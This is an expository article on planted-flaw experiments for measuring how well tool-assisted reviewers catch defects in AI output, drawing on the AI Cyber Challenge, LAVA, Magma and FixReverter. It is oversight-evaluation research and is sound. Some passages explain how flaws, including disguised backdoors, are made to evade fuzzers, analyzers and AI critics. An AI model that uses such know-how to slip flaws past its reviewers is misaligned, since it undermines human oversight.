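# Building sets of planted flaws for oversight experiments in which reviewers have tools

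## What a detection rate means when reviewers have tools

People who supervise AI systems do much of that work by reviewing the code, answers or plans that a system produces and looking for flaws. It is hard to measure how well they do this on natural work, because nobody knows how many flaws the work contains, so nobody can calculate the share caught. Experimenters can get around this by planting flaws, which means deliberately putting defects in a work product so that they know what reviewers should find. The detection rate is the share of these planted flaws that reviewers catch, so it always applies to a particular set of flaws.

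*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as though they had caught it in code review. Contractors from the same pool, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the programs, spending about fifty minutes on each. Some worked alone, while others started from a language model's draft review, which they could edit, cut or add to. Raters who had the original bug description then judged whether each review had caught the bug.

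Tool-equipped reviewers are reviewers who may use automatic checkers or AI assistants while they work. Their detection rate combines the flaws the tools would have caught on their own with the additional flaws the people caught. The share of each depends on the flaws and on what the tools can detect.

### What the tools can and cannot see

A static analyzer looks for defects by reading code without running it, so it can flag a fault in code that no test reaches. Simple analyzers match the text against known bad patterns, such as a call to a dangerous library function. More elaborate ones trace how data moves through a program or work through its possible paths. But an analyzer finds only what its rules describe. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 analyzers and found that most concentrate on a few well-known weaknesses, such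 as injection flaws and memory errors. Analyzers can also raise many warnings about a flawed file without any of them concerning the flaw. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three analyzers in seven configurations on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half of them vulnerable and half already repaired, and found that the vulnerable code drew hardly any more alerts than the repaired code. Every configuration scored between 0.495 and 0.526 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

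A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash on their own. For example, a program may read past the end of a buffer and carry on. Fuzzing is therefore usually combined with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to make the program crash when such an error occurs. *NIFuzz* (2025) explains that each sanitizer covers its own class of errors. AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds accesses and the use of memory after its release, MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory that the program never initialised, and ThreadSanitizer detects data races, in which parts of a program touch the same memory without coordination. A crash is strong evidence of a bug, so fuzzers raise few false alarms, but they miss faults that never cause a crash and faults in code they never execute. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) singles out logic bugs,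 in which the program does the wrong thing without crashing. Static analyzers don't find these reliably either, because finding them usually requires reasoning about complex conditions. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line without triggering the fault. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function that a fuzzer executed 1,910 times without hitting the value that makes it divide by zero. The same article reports that a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, after seven years of continuous fuzzing that had reached about 19% of its code.

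An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and points out problems in it. It can find flaws without a rule to match or a crash to observe, it can compare what a program does with what somebody asked for, and reviewers can use it on essays and plans, which analyzers and fuzzers can't check. The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. It also invented bugs more often than people did, and across the models they tried, those that invented more also caught more. A critic's catch rate therefore means little without its rate of false claims. A critic's answers also vary, so it can catch a flaw in one sample and miss it in the next. These results come from GPT-4-era models and mostly short Python programs. Current critics should do better, but the trade-off between catching and inventing bugs may well remain.

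### The tool-only run

Experimenters can find out what the tools contribute by running them on the flaw set with no human judgement. This tool-only run is the baseline, and any planted flaw it misses is a residual flaw.

A large example is the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven finalist teams used fully automatic systems to look for vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, where the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most written by hand. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same projects. Each run lasted up to six hours, and a flaw counted as found if any of three runs hit it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of 40 in the C projects but only 4 of 23 in the Java projects, partly because the Java programs expect inputs with richer structure.

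The share of flaws that reviewers find depends partly on their tools and how those tools are set up. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on 861 automatically inserted bugs. AFL found 15. After one change of setting, which gave it a dictionary of constants taken from the compiled program, it found 655, because most of the inserted bugs fire when part of the input equals such a constant. Static analyzers depend similarly on their rules. *CASTLE* (2025) cites earlier work by Bennett in which standard analyzers detected between 11.2% and 26.5% of flaws, and 44.7% after he added enhanced rules. For fuzzers, the choice of sanitizer also matters. One flaw in the AI Cyber Challenge, an integer overflow, required a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only one of the seven systems handled it.

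A tool can also fail while reporting success. In the runs by Tang and colleagues, the analyzer Semgrep reported success on every case, but 79% of the cases carried messages about code it could not parse or rules that had timed out. An experimenter who checked only the exit status would count missed flaws in those cases as residual, though Semgrep may never have read them properly.

A detection rate also depends on what counts as a catch. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran 13 fuzzers and five static analyzers on Magma, a collection of 112 real bugs put back into newer versions of the programs they came from. They first used an automatic count, which credited an analyzer if it reported roughly the right type of weakness in the right function. By that count, fuzzers alone caught 33 bugs, analyzers alone caught 30, both caught 10,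 and neither caught 39. Two researchers then read the alerts and judged whether a code reviewer could identify the bug from them. By this stricter count, the analyzers caught 12 bugs instead of 40. Together, the tools caught 65% of the bugs by the automatic count and between 38% and 49% by the stricter one, depending on how many of the 12 the fuzzers had also caught. The stricter count is better for an experiment with human reviewers, because an alert should count as a catch only if it leads the reviewer to the flaw.

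### How easy flaws inflate the result

Let *a* be the share of planted flaws that the tools catch alone, and *h* the share of the residual flaws that the reviewers catch. The detection rate is then

D = a + (1 − a)h

If the tools catch 60 of 100 flaws (a = 0.6) and reviewers catch 40% of the rest (h = 0.4), the reviewers add 16 and the experiment reports a detection rate of 76%. On a second set of 100 flaws, of which the tools catch only 10, the same reviewers catch 36 of the remaining 90, and the detection rate is 46%. The rates differ only because the tools catch more of the first set. Reviewers who caught none of the flaws the tools missed would still score 60% on the first set, well above the 46% that the more capable reviewers score on the second.

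Easy flaws also make differences between reviewers look smaller. If training raised h from 0.4 to 0.8, the detection rate would rise by 16 points on the easier set (from 76% to 92%) and by 36 points on the harder set (from 46% to 82%).

The spread in actual tool-only runs is at least as wide as in the example. The table puts the measured shares into the formula with h held at 0.4. The last column is only a calculation, because none of these projects had human reviewers look for the flaws.

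| Flaw set and tool-only run | Tools alone (a) | Detection rate if h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, Java projects | 17% | 50% |
| AI Cyber Challenge, C projects | 75% | 85% |
| Automatically inserted bugs, AFL without dictionary | 2% | 41% |
| The same bugs, AFL with dictionary | 76% | 86% |
| Magma, automatic matching of alerts | 65% | 79% |
| Magma, alerts read by researchers | 38–49% | 63–69% |

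The two AFL rows cover the same bugs in the same programs, but changing a single setting changes the result by 45 points. There is some reason to think planted flaws tend to be easy to find unless somebody takes care to prevent it. The programs that Bundt and colleagues used also contained 50 real, publicly reported bugs, and their eight fuzzers found none of them.

The formula rests on two assumptions. One is that reviewers accept every true alert. This is nearly reasonable for fuzzers, although some systems in the AI Cyber Challenge threw away valid crashes because they re-ran the input once and the crash needed a second execution. It is unrealistic for static analyzers. The five analyzers in the Magma study produced about 44,000 alerts for 112 known bugs, and a reviewer would have to find every true alert among them. The assumption is doubtful for AI critics. OpenAI contractors who started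 from a model's draft commonly deleted some of its comments. Many of those were presumably wrong, but the contractors may also have deleted correct ones. If reviewers accept a share *r* of the true alerts and do not find the rejected flaws some other way, the rate becomes ra + (1 − a)h. In the first example, r = 0.5 gives 30 + 16 = 46%, which is also the score on the harder set, so a published figure of 46% could come from either situation.

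The other assumption is that h does not depend on the tools. People may read better or worse when a tool has gone over the work before them. Also, if a stronger tool removes the flaws that people find easy, the remaining ones will be harder on average, and h will fall even though the reviewers are as good as before. So a value of h measured with one toolset is only a guess at its value with another.

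### Three questions an experiment may ask

If an experimenter wants to know how well people and tools do together, D is the right number, provided that the flaws resemble those that turn up in use. Flaws that the tools catch belong in the set in their natural proportion, because the tools will also catch such flaws in practice.

Someone deciding whether to hire reviewers, or how to train them, wants to know what people add to the tools. h measures this, and it depends only on the residual flaws, so 60 of the 100 flaws in the easier example above don't help estimate it. The AI Cyber Challenge allows a similar calculation for machines. The fuzzer left 29 residual flaws, and the seven finalist systems together found 22, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to the language models in those systems. This figure is much more informative about the language models than any overall score, although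 it pools seven systems and so overstates how well each one did.

Testing the system against an author who anticipates it requires an informed author, who knows which tools the reviewers have and may run them on a draft flaw. McAleese and colleagues used a mild form of this. Their contractors had access to a critic and were to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. Although the rule was loose, the bugs became noticeably harder to find, for both the research team and the critics. A detection rate on such flaws measures how well the system holds up against authors who try to evade it, not how often ordinary mistakes get through.

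A detection rate can mislead when it is used to answer a question the set of flaws wasn't built for. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge deliberately made most of the flaws in some C projects easy for fuzzers to find, because they wanted to use those projects to test whether the systems could repair flaws and recognise duplicates. The choice was sensible for that purpose, but it means the fuzzer's 30 out of 40 reflects how the set was designed and doesn't measure what fuzzers find in C code generally.

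All three questions concern flaws that somebody already understands, but much of the interest in oversight comes from the prospect of work that reviewers cannot fully follow. The superhuman-planner gap is the difference between catching flaws made by people or current models and catching flaws in plans made by a system more capable than its reviewers. Planted-flaw experiments measure only the first, because the experimenters must understand a flaw well enough to judge whether a reviewer caught it.

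The four main views on how to make the flaws differ in their main priority for a flaw set. The first favours a realistic mix, including flaws the tools can catch, so that the set resembles ordinary mistakes. The second would put real flaws from the work's history back into it. The third relies on informed authors to write flaws that challenge the tools. The fourth uses models to write the flaws, so that the set matches what AI systems themselves get wrong.

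## The case for a realistic mix that includes flaws tools can catch

Institutions that review the work of AI systems will give their reviewers automatic tools, and the reviewers will use them. On this view, the overseer is the people and the tools together, and a fair test uses the mix of flaws they would meet in practice, including those the tools catch on their own. Removing these flaws makes the overseer look weaker than it is. In the earlier example, the tools caught 60 of 100 flaws and the reviewers caught 40% of the rest, so 24 got through. An experimenter who removed the 60 beforehand would report a detection rate of 40%, and a manager who took this as the rate for everyday work would expect 60 of every 100 flaws to get through.

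Removing the flaws that tools can catch also spoils comparisons between tools. If an experimenter drops every flaw that one fuzzer catches, that fuzzer necessarily scores zero on the rest, and a worse fuzzer may score above it. Also, a tool that can catch a flaw doesn't always catch it, because somebody has to set the tool up, keep it running and understand its output. A set without such flaws can't show whether the overseer manages this.

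The premise that institutions will have the tools looks sound for code. When the AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025, DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems as open source and promised the other three within weeks. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task and announces another $1.4 million in prizes for bringing the technology into critical infrastructure. By 2026, finalists were applying what they had learned to widely used open-source packages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The premise is weaker for plans and essays, where reviewers have only AI critics to help them.

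### How the organisers made the flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge is also the best test of this view, because its organisers planted a mix of flaws in real software and researchers later ran an ordinary fuzzer on all of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final lasted about 143 hours and had 48 scored challenges, built from 24 open-source projects. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 16 challenges, a system had to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had to look for flaws in a set of changes to the code, much as a reviewer of a proposed change would. Of the 63 planted flaws, 33 were in the whole-codebase challenges and 30 were in the sets of changes.

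To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw, usually by crashing the program. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, explains that unplanted bugs also counted if a system could demonstrate them in the same way. Some challenges contained no planted flaw and were used only to search for unknown bugs.

*PatchIsland* (2026) describes 63 flaws, most of which experts wrote by hand to reflect real vulnerabilities. The experts modelled these on publicly known vulnerabilities but did not copy them. A language model could recall a copied flaw instead of finding it if its training data included the original vulnerability and its repair. A few of the 63 were real, previously unknown vulnerabilities that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

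Some flaws followed their models more closely than others. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, the organisers' design notes for one challenge, describes four flaws in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. Two of them reimplement bugs that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, had recorded. Another is in an invented feature, and its author drew only on the fact that C programs often handle text badly. The last is a disguised backdoor. The first two are close to being old bugs put back, which may be why *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) described the flaws as often historic ones that the organisers had re-injected. Trail of Bits, which went on to finish second, published that post during the final. Zhang and colleagues had the organisers' documents, so their account of mostly new flaws is the safer one for the final.

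The organisers deliberately made all four systemd flaws "trivially fuzzable". Several can be triggered through more than one harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to one part of a project. A system would therefore collect many different-looking crashes and have to work out which had the same cause, then repair that cause. For the flaw in the invented feature, the notes predict that an AI system would add a bounds check or a more complicated memory allocation, which stops the crash, whereas a maintainer would accept only a fix that removes the faulty pointer. Five teams scored for crashing inputs in this challenge and three for repairs.

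Zhang and colleagues report the same intention for Wireshark, a network analysis program, and shadowsocks-libev, a proxy. These two projects and systemd contain 21 of the 40 C flaws. Easy discoveries made sense because the competition was mainly about repair, with up to six points for a repair and up to two for a crashing input. The researchers also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a crashing input for each flaw and asked it for repairs. Experts read the 53 repairs that passed every automatic check and rejected 20. So a flaw that is easy to find can still test judgement, but a detection rate doesn't measure this.

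The organisers also planted false alarms, which a realistic mix should include if reviewers will work from tool output. They sent the systems eight true and five false reports in the format that static analyzers use, and asked whether each was true. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. The sample is tiny, but the task is close to what human reviewers do with an analyzer's alerts.

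### What the fuzzer found, and what the systems added

For their tool-only run, Zhang and colleagues used a fuzzer from the winning team's system, with the competition's settings and 16 processor cores for each harness. The three six-hour runs found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%) and took up to 8,906 processor-core hours in all. The Java programs were harder for the fuzzer because their inputs had a richer structure, because many of their flaws make a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers are poorly suited to finding, and because the fuzzer started from poorer example inputs.

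The researchers gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it only on harnesses they knew could reach a planted flaw, while the competing systems faced 301 harnesses with no indication of which ones could. On the other hand, the fuzzer might have found more flaws with more than six hours. The figure of 34 is best taken as what a competent team could expect from ordinary fuzzing aimed at the right harnesses.

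Two versions of the systems' own total are in circulation. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides for the prize ceremony, Carney reported that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which matches Zhang and colleagues' count, and left the 54 unchanged, so the rate is 86%.

By their count, the systems found 22 residual flaws, eight in C and 14 in Java. The systems found 54 flaws in all, so the other 32 were among the 34 that the fuzzer could find.

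| Planted flaws | Number | Found by at least one system | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer found them | 34 | 32 | 94% |
| Fuzzer missed them, C | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Fuzzer missed them, Java | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| All residual flaws | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| All flaws | 63 | 54 | 86% |

The 94% is calculated from two sources, so it holds only if DARPA and Zhang and colleagues counted discoveries in the same way. The details they give are consistent with that. By the table, two C flaws and five Java flaws should have escaped both the fuzzer and the systems. Zhang and colleagues name two such C flaws, both in curl, a data-transfer program and library. They trace the remaining failures to a single harness for PDFBox, a library for PDF files, which held six flaws. One of these made the program hang so readily that the fuzzer kept hitting it and could not reach others behind it.

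The easy flaws raised the headline figure to 86%, only about ten points above the 76% rate on residual flaws. The systems were doing well on flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, so the 86% was not mainly a measure of fuzzing. But there were only 29 residual flaws, and a 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from about 58% to 88%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the flaws as independent and several of them share a harness.

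It matters more that the table pools results from seven systems. Six of them each found between 7 and 16 of the residual flaws, or 24% to 55%, and the seventh found none. The winning team had 43 accepted crashing inputs in all, some possibly for unplanted bugs, so it found at most 68% of the planted flaws. An institution that ran only one of these systems would have had results well below those in the table.

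Seeing which lines had changed also helped the systems. Of the 22 residual flaws they found, 15 were in challenges that provided this information. The researchers credit the language models with most of this success, since the two systems that included fuzzers designed to target particular code found no such flaws that the others had missed. Reviewers of proposed changes also see which lines changed, so this feature of the set is realistic for them, but not for someone who inspects a whole codebase.

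The proportions of C and Java flaws in the set affect the fuzzer's rate much more than the systems' rate. The fuzzer found 75% of the C flaws and 17% of the Java flaws. The systems together found between 90% and 95% in C and between 70% and 78% in Java, depending on which language the two fuzzer-findable flaws they missed were in. A larger share of Java flaws would have lowered the fuzzer's rate sharply and the systems' rate only moderately.

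This makes it hard to interpret changes between rounds. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37%, and DARPA presented the rise to 86% as a sign of how far the technology had advanced. Better technology probably explains much of the rise, but the two rounds used different flaws, and Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on those from the final, so we can't tell how much came from an easier set.

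The strongest evidence for keeping easy flaws in the set is that systems sometimes missed them. In shadowsocks-libev, one function had five flaws of the same type on different lines, and several systems counted them as one and reported too few. A Wireshark challenge produced about a terabyte of compiled files, and the researchers suspect that it brought down the systems of the second- and third-placed teams, which scored little afterwards. The winner's lead came mostly from the later phases, when other teams were missing flaws that fuzzing could find. The researchers estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a basic repair agent would have placed in the top three if it had run reliably. A set made only of residual flaws would have hidden most of these failures, which would matter a good deal to anyone who depended on such a system.

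### Stenberg's objection

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, called the flaws planted in it rather straightforward. Three were in handlers for network protocols that the competition's organisers had made up, and each used a null pointer, which points to no valid memory. He called one of these crude and the other two nearly copies of it. Another flaw copied a header of any length into a 64-byte buffer. The remaining two were a debug message that let outside text act as formatting instructions and a table of seconds with no entry for a leap second. Stenberg suspected that many current AI tools would find all of these, and thought future competitions should be harder. He added that he had hardly looked at the other projects and that harder flaws would make more work for the organisers.

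The competition's results don't clearly support him. Zhang and colleagues list exactly three null-pointer flaws in curl, so these must be the ones in the invented protocols. The fuzzer missed all three. The systems found one, and nobody found the other two. The systems also found the header flaw, which the fuzzer missed.

The disagreement comes mostly from what counts as finding a flaw. Stenberg was reading the faulty lines, and anyone who knows C can see what is wrong with them. A competitor had to build an input that reached those lines. For the two null-pointer flaws that nobody found, the input had to pass through a chain of transformations, which were bit operations in one case and encryption followed by a text encoding in the other. Zhang and colleagues think that the language models' small errors added up over these steps. Human reviewers usually only have to point at a flaw and explain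 it, so for them Stenberg's judgement may be a better guide than the competition's scores. He did have the advantage of seeing each flaw on its own, though, while the changes that contained them were 657 to 1,252 lines long and covered two dozen or more files.

The organisers' reasons answer part of Stenberg's complaint. Made-up protocols can't appear in a model's training data, and concern about training data presumably also explains why the organisers didn't put old curl vulnerabilities back, a choice that puzzled him. They also cared more about getting systems that could cope with many kinds of real software than about difficulty. They largely succeeded, as Zhang and colleagues conclude that the challenges favoured breadth over difficulty.

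These reasons don't make the flaws realistic, however. A reviewer may become suspicious of a protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" before reading its code. Zhang and colleagues describe three of the 63 flaws, including one of the null-pointer flaws in curl, as backdoors like those in hacking contests, which are marked with the word "flag" and which a repairer could just delete. If reviewers catch a flaw because it looks planted, the detection rate overstates how well they would do on ordinary mistakes, and a tool-only run won't reveal this.

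Stenberg also suspected that the teams' real difficulty was the number of other potential problems their tools reported, some real and some not. His point about false alarms applies to any mixed set. One AI tool had recently given the curl developers more than 600 potential issues. The competition penalised wrong submissions, but only lightly at first. A team with half its submissions wrong on a challenge lost about 6% of its points there. Human reviewers lose time to false alarms, so an experiment with them should record how much.

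### What a tool-only run can and cannot rescue

Running the tools alone on a mixed set can separate their contribution from everyone else's, which answers the main objection to such sets. The competition's tool-only run took place after the final, and nobody had to repeat the final because the organisers had kept the flaws and a record of which teams found which. This made it possible to split the headline figure of 86% into separate rates for flaws the fuzzer found and flaws it missed. An experimenter who keeps the same records can repeat the analysis whenever the tools improve.

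But the division depends on which tools were run. The 29 residual flaws are the ones a fuzzer missed, and the null-pointer flaws in curl show that other tools may catch what a fuzzer misses. An AI critic that only had to point at the faulty line might find them immediately. If reviewers will have a fuzzer, an analyzer and a critic, the baseline should include all three.

The run also doesn't measure what people add to the AI systems or the fuzzer, because the competition's rules strictly prohibited human interaction, as Trail of Bits (2025) noted after the final. The 76% measures only what AI systems add to a fuzzer. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a later system tested on the 40 C flaws, was compared with Claude Code, and a person could spend up to two hours per challenge guiding Claude Code's analysis. This comes a little closer, but that person was helping to search for a crash, which is a different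 task from deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

A tool-only run also does not show whether the mix has natural proportions, which the argument for a mixed set requires. The organisers chose their proportions to suit a competition about repair. Comparing the planted flaws with the unplanted bugs that the systems found gives a check biased towards what such tools detect, because the systems could only report bugs they managed to find. DARPA counted 18 of these unplanted bugs at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. In Java they were mostly stack overflows and exhausted memory, while the planted Java flaws also included command injection and access to files outside the permitted folder.

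There may be no single natural proportion of flaws that tools can catch. Code that has been fuzzed continuously for years should have relatively few flaws left that a fuzzer finds in six hours, while newly written code may have many. If developers or AI systems run the tools before submitting their code, most of the flaws that reach reviewers will be residual ones, which the tools missed. In that case, realism is a reason to plant only residual flaws. An experimenter therefore has to decide when in the process the review takes place before choosing the mix.

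Better tools also leave fewer flaws for measuring human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers had all seven finalists' systems, and the systems performed as they did in the final. The tools would catch 54 of the 63 flaws and leave nine. If the reviewers caught four of those nine, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 19% to 73%, which would hardly distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. To leave 29 flaws again, the experimenter would need to plant about 203 in the same proportions, and experts would have to write most of them by hand.

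## The case for putting back real flaws instead of inventing them

Few experimenters could afford to have experts write 203 flaws. A program can insert thousands at little cost, but it follows fixed rules. People who favour real flaws object that a tool suited to those rules will find nearly every flaw the program inserts while missing the mistakes developers make. They would instead take a flaw that developers once made and later fixed, and undo the fix. The experimenter can then use the record of the fix to determine what a reviewer should find.

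### How LAVA makes a flaw

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for adding memory errors to C programs automatically. LAVA first labels every byte of an ordinary input file and runs the program on it. As the program copies and combines the bytes, LAVA tracks which labels reach which variables. It also counts how many branches each byte has influenced and how many steps of computation separate each variable from the input.

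LAVA then picks bytes that have decided few or no branches and that reach some variable almost unchanged. The program barely uses these bytes, so they can take any value without changing the path it follows. Such bytes are common. For example, when `file`, which identifies file types, reads a Linux executable, it doesn't use the bytes that give the position of one of the executable's tables.

Next, LAVA looks for a later point in the run where a wrong value would cause a memory error, such as a call that copies data to an address. It adds code that shifts the address, but only if the chosen bytes equal a set value. In the paper's running example, the original program copies data to the address d. The altered program copies it to

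d + (b == 0x6c617661) × b

where b holds four bytes of the input. For almost every input the comparison gives 0 and nothing changes. If b equals the set value, the comparison gives 1, and the program writes about 1.8 billion bytes beyond where it should.

Finally, LAVA recompiles the program and runs it on an input file containing the trigger value. If the program crashes, LAVA keeps the flaw and the input that triggers it. In tests on four programs, between 10% and 53% of the candidate flaws passed. A flaw in `file` takes about 15 seconds to make. However, LAVA inserts only out-of-bounds reads and writes, and its creators were not hopeful that it could soon insert logic errors or cryptographic flaws. It also sometimes added bugs by accident, which they had to remove before running their tools again.

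### From 2% to 69% in two years

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues used LAVA to build a set called LAVA-M, with 2,265 flaws in four small Linux utilities. They ran two tools on each utility for five hours: a fuzzer and a tool that used symbolic execution, which works out what conditions an input must meet to make the program follow a given path, then uses a solver to find such an input. Together the tools found 41 flaws, or 1.8%, and both found only two of the same flaws. The figure is low partly because one utility, `who`, held 2,136 of the flaws and the tools found only 18 of them. In the other three utilities, they found 23 of 129, or 18%.

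LAVA's creators took the small overlap between the tools' findings as a sign that its flaws did not favour one search strategy. But in another test, they put 69 flaws into `file` and varied how many values would trigger each one. The fuzzer found none of the flaws that needed one exact value out of 4.3 billion, and 79% of those that any of about two million values could trigger. So by choosing how many values would trigger a flaw, the experimenters largely determined the fuzzer's score.

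Triggering any flaw in LAVA-M requires one exact value. A fuzzer that guesses at random will almost never hit it, but one that can measure how close it came needs far fewer tries. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) does this by tracking which input bytes feed each comparison in the program and changing them step by step to reduce the difference between the two sides. For a trigger of the form b = C, it reduces |b − C| to zero.

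Angora found all the listed flaws in three of the utilities and 1,443 of the 2,136 in `who`, or 69% of the whole set. It took at most 45 minutes per utility, while AFL found 10 flaws in total with five hours per utility. Angora also triggered 103 inserted flaws that LAVA's creators couldn't trigger and had left off their list. Finch, a fuzzer presented in *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023), later found 2,229 flaws in `who` within a day, more than the number listed.

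This success carried over only partly to ordinary software. In the same work, day-long runs on real programs found one previously unknown bug with Finch in tiffcp and one with Angora in strip, where the other fuzzers found nothing. Nobody knows how many bugs those programs contained, so these results don't give a detection rate. Chen and Chen provide a better comparison, because they also ran Angora and AFL for five hours on real programs. Angora produced more distinct crashes on every program with reported counts, for example 52 against 19 on one and 40 against 4 on another. LAVA-M had therefore ranked the two fuzzers correctly, but it greatly exaggerated Angora's lead, which was 1,572 flaws to 10.

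### Real and invented flaws in the same programs

The most direct test of invented flaws against real ones comes from Bundt and colleagues. Three of them (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and Robertson) had helped to create LAVA, so the group had reason to hope that LAVA's flaws would compare well with real ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, four of them the LAVA-M utilities and the other 16 from Rode0day, a recurring competition to find inserted flaws. Across eight experiments, they varied settings such as the number of processors, the use of a dictionary and the length of the runs, from one day to 28. The experiments used more than 83 years of processor time.

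The fuzzers found a total of 828 of the 978 flaws inserted in the 16 Rode0day targets, or 85%. One target accounts for 96 of the 150 misses, and its flaws came from an experimental method that cannot guarantee that a flaw can be triggered. Without that target, the fuzzers found 94%.

Three of the Rode0day targets (versions of `file`, the SQLite database and the network traffic analyser tcpdump) also contained real, publicly reported flaws. In these three programs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 inserted flaws and none of the 50 real ones.

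The zero makes the difference look larger than it is. Most of the real flaws corrupt memory without causing a crash, so finding them requires AddressSanitizer. The researchers had left it off because LAVA's flaws crash the program even without it. In tcpdump, 17 of the real flaws needed command-line options that the experiments never used, so no input could have triggered them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four real flaws in `file`, but only in some of the day-long runs and never more than one per run. Reviewers who set up their fuzzers properly should therefore find some of the real flaws.

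Bundt and colleagues' explanation for the gap still looks sound after these corrections. They measured how far the flaws lay from the "main path", meaning the steps through the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 inserted flaws, 172 were at most one step away, as one would expect, since LAVA places flaws along a path that a known input has already taken. The real flaws lay further off. In SQLite, the inputs that trigger the known flaws run 10,454 blocks of code, 34% of which no fuzzer reached in any experiment. In `file`, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 such blocks, but triggering the two real flaws that don't need AddressSanitizer required an input to pass through at least two functions away from the main path. This distance matters because the time a fuzzer needs to reach new code grows exponentially.

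Better insertion rules narrowed the gap only a little. One revision made a flaw depend on three input values instead of one, for example by requiring that xy − z equal a constant. Several fuzzers found solutions with x and y set to 0 or 1, which made the equation as easy to solve as the original one-value condition. The typical time to find a flaw rose from about one minute in the easier LAVA-M targets to about four minutes in the easier Rode0day targets. In the harder Rode0day targets it was about three hours, which is still well within the time ordinarily given to fuzzing. The few flaws inserted by hand were about as hard to find as those from the revised LAVA, so writing flaws by hand does not guarantee that they will be hard to find.

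The real flaws were also hard to find because OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing `file` for years and had presumably found most of the easy ones. The comparison is therefore between newly inserted flaws and flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. It doesn't show that fresh mistakes in newly written code are harder to find than inserted flaws, and a reviewer of an AI system's code will mostly face fresh mistakes. Bundt and colleagues wanted to improve inserted flaws, not abandon them, since no other method provides so many with so little effort.

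### Putting fixes into reverse

One way to get real flaws into current software is to port them forward by hand. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, did this for 118 bugs in seven widely used programs. For each bug, they searched the project's reports, found the change that had fixed it and worked out which lines to undo in the latest version. They then worked out the condition that triggers the fault and added a check just before the faulty code. The check records whether an input reaches that code and whether it meets the condition, so an experimenter can see how close a tool came to triggering the fault. Human reviewers should get a copy without these checks, because the checks mark the position of every flaw.

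This takes skilled reading, and about a third of the fixes spanned more than one block of code. But it doesn't require experts. Two undergraduates with no background in software security added over 60 bugs in one semester.

The ported flaws can stop working as the software changes. Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, returned to 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities after four years, choosing ones with a publicly available input that triggers them. Reversing the fixes automatically worked for none of them, and undoing the fixes by hand in the latest versions worked for 17. They revived nine more by also reversing other changes, and gave up on six. In about half the cases the obstacle was a new check on the input somewhere else in the program. If a newer check makes the old flaw harmless, a reviewer who passes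 the code is right, but the experiment would count a miss. A flaw should therefore go into the set only if an input still triggers it.

Magma's maintainers had the same problem. In *The Impact of Magma* (2026), Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues report that 57 of 138 bugs no longer applied because the code had changed. They repaired most of these and dropped 11, then ran three fuzzers for 24 hours each on the remaining 127. The fuzzers reached the code of 77 bugs and triggered 43. For the other 34, they ran the code without meeting the condition for the fault, which a measure of code coverage would not show.

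*FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) automated the idea by using patterns instead of individual fixes. The team studied 814 known vulnerabilities and based three patterns on the fixes for 170 of them. In 155 of the 170, the developers had added a check that stops the program from continuing with a bad value, for instance by returning early if a pointer is null. FixReverter looks for similar checks anywhere in a program and removes them. Before removing one, it uses static analysis to confirm that the program can reach that point and that the unchecked value is later used as a pointer. It then runs the altered program on a sample input and discards the flaws that show up at once.

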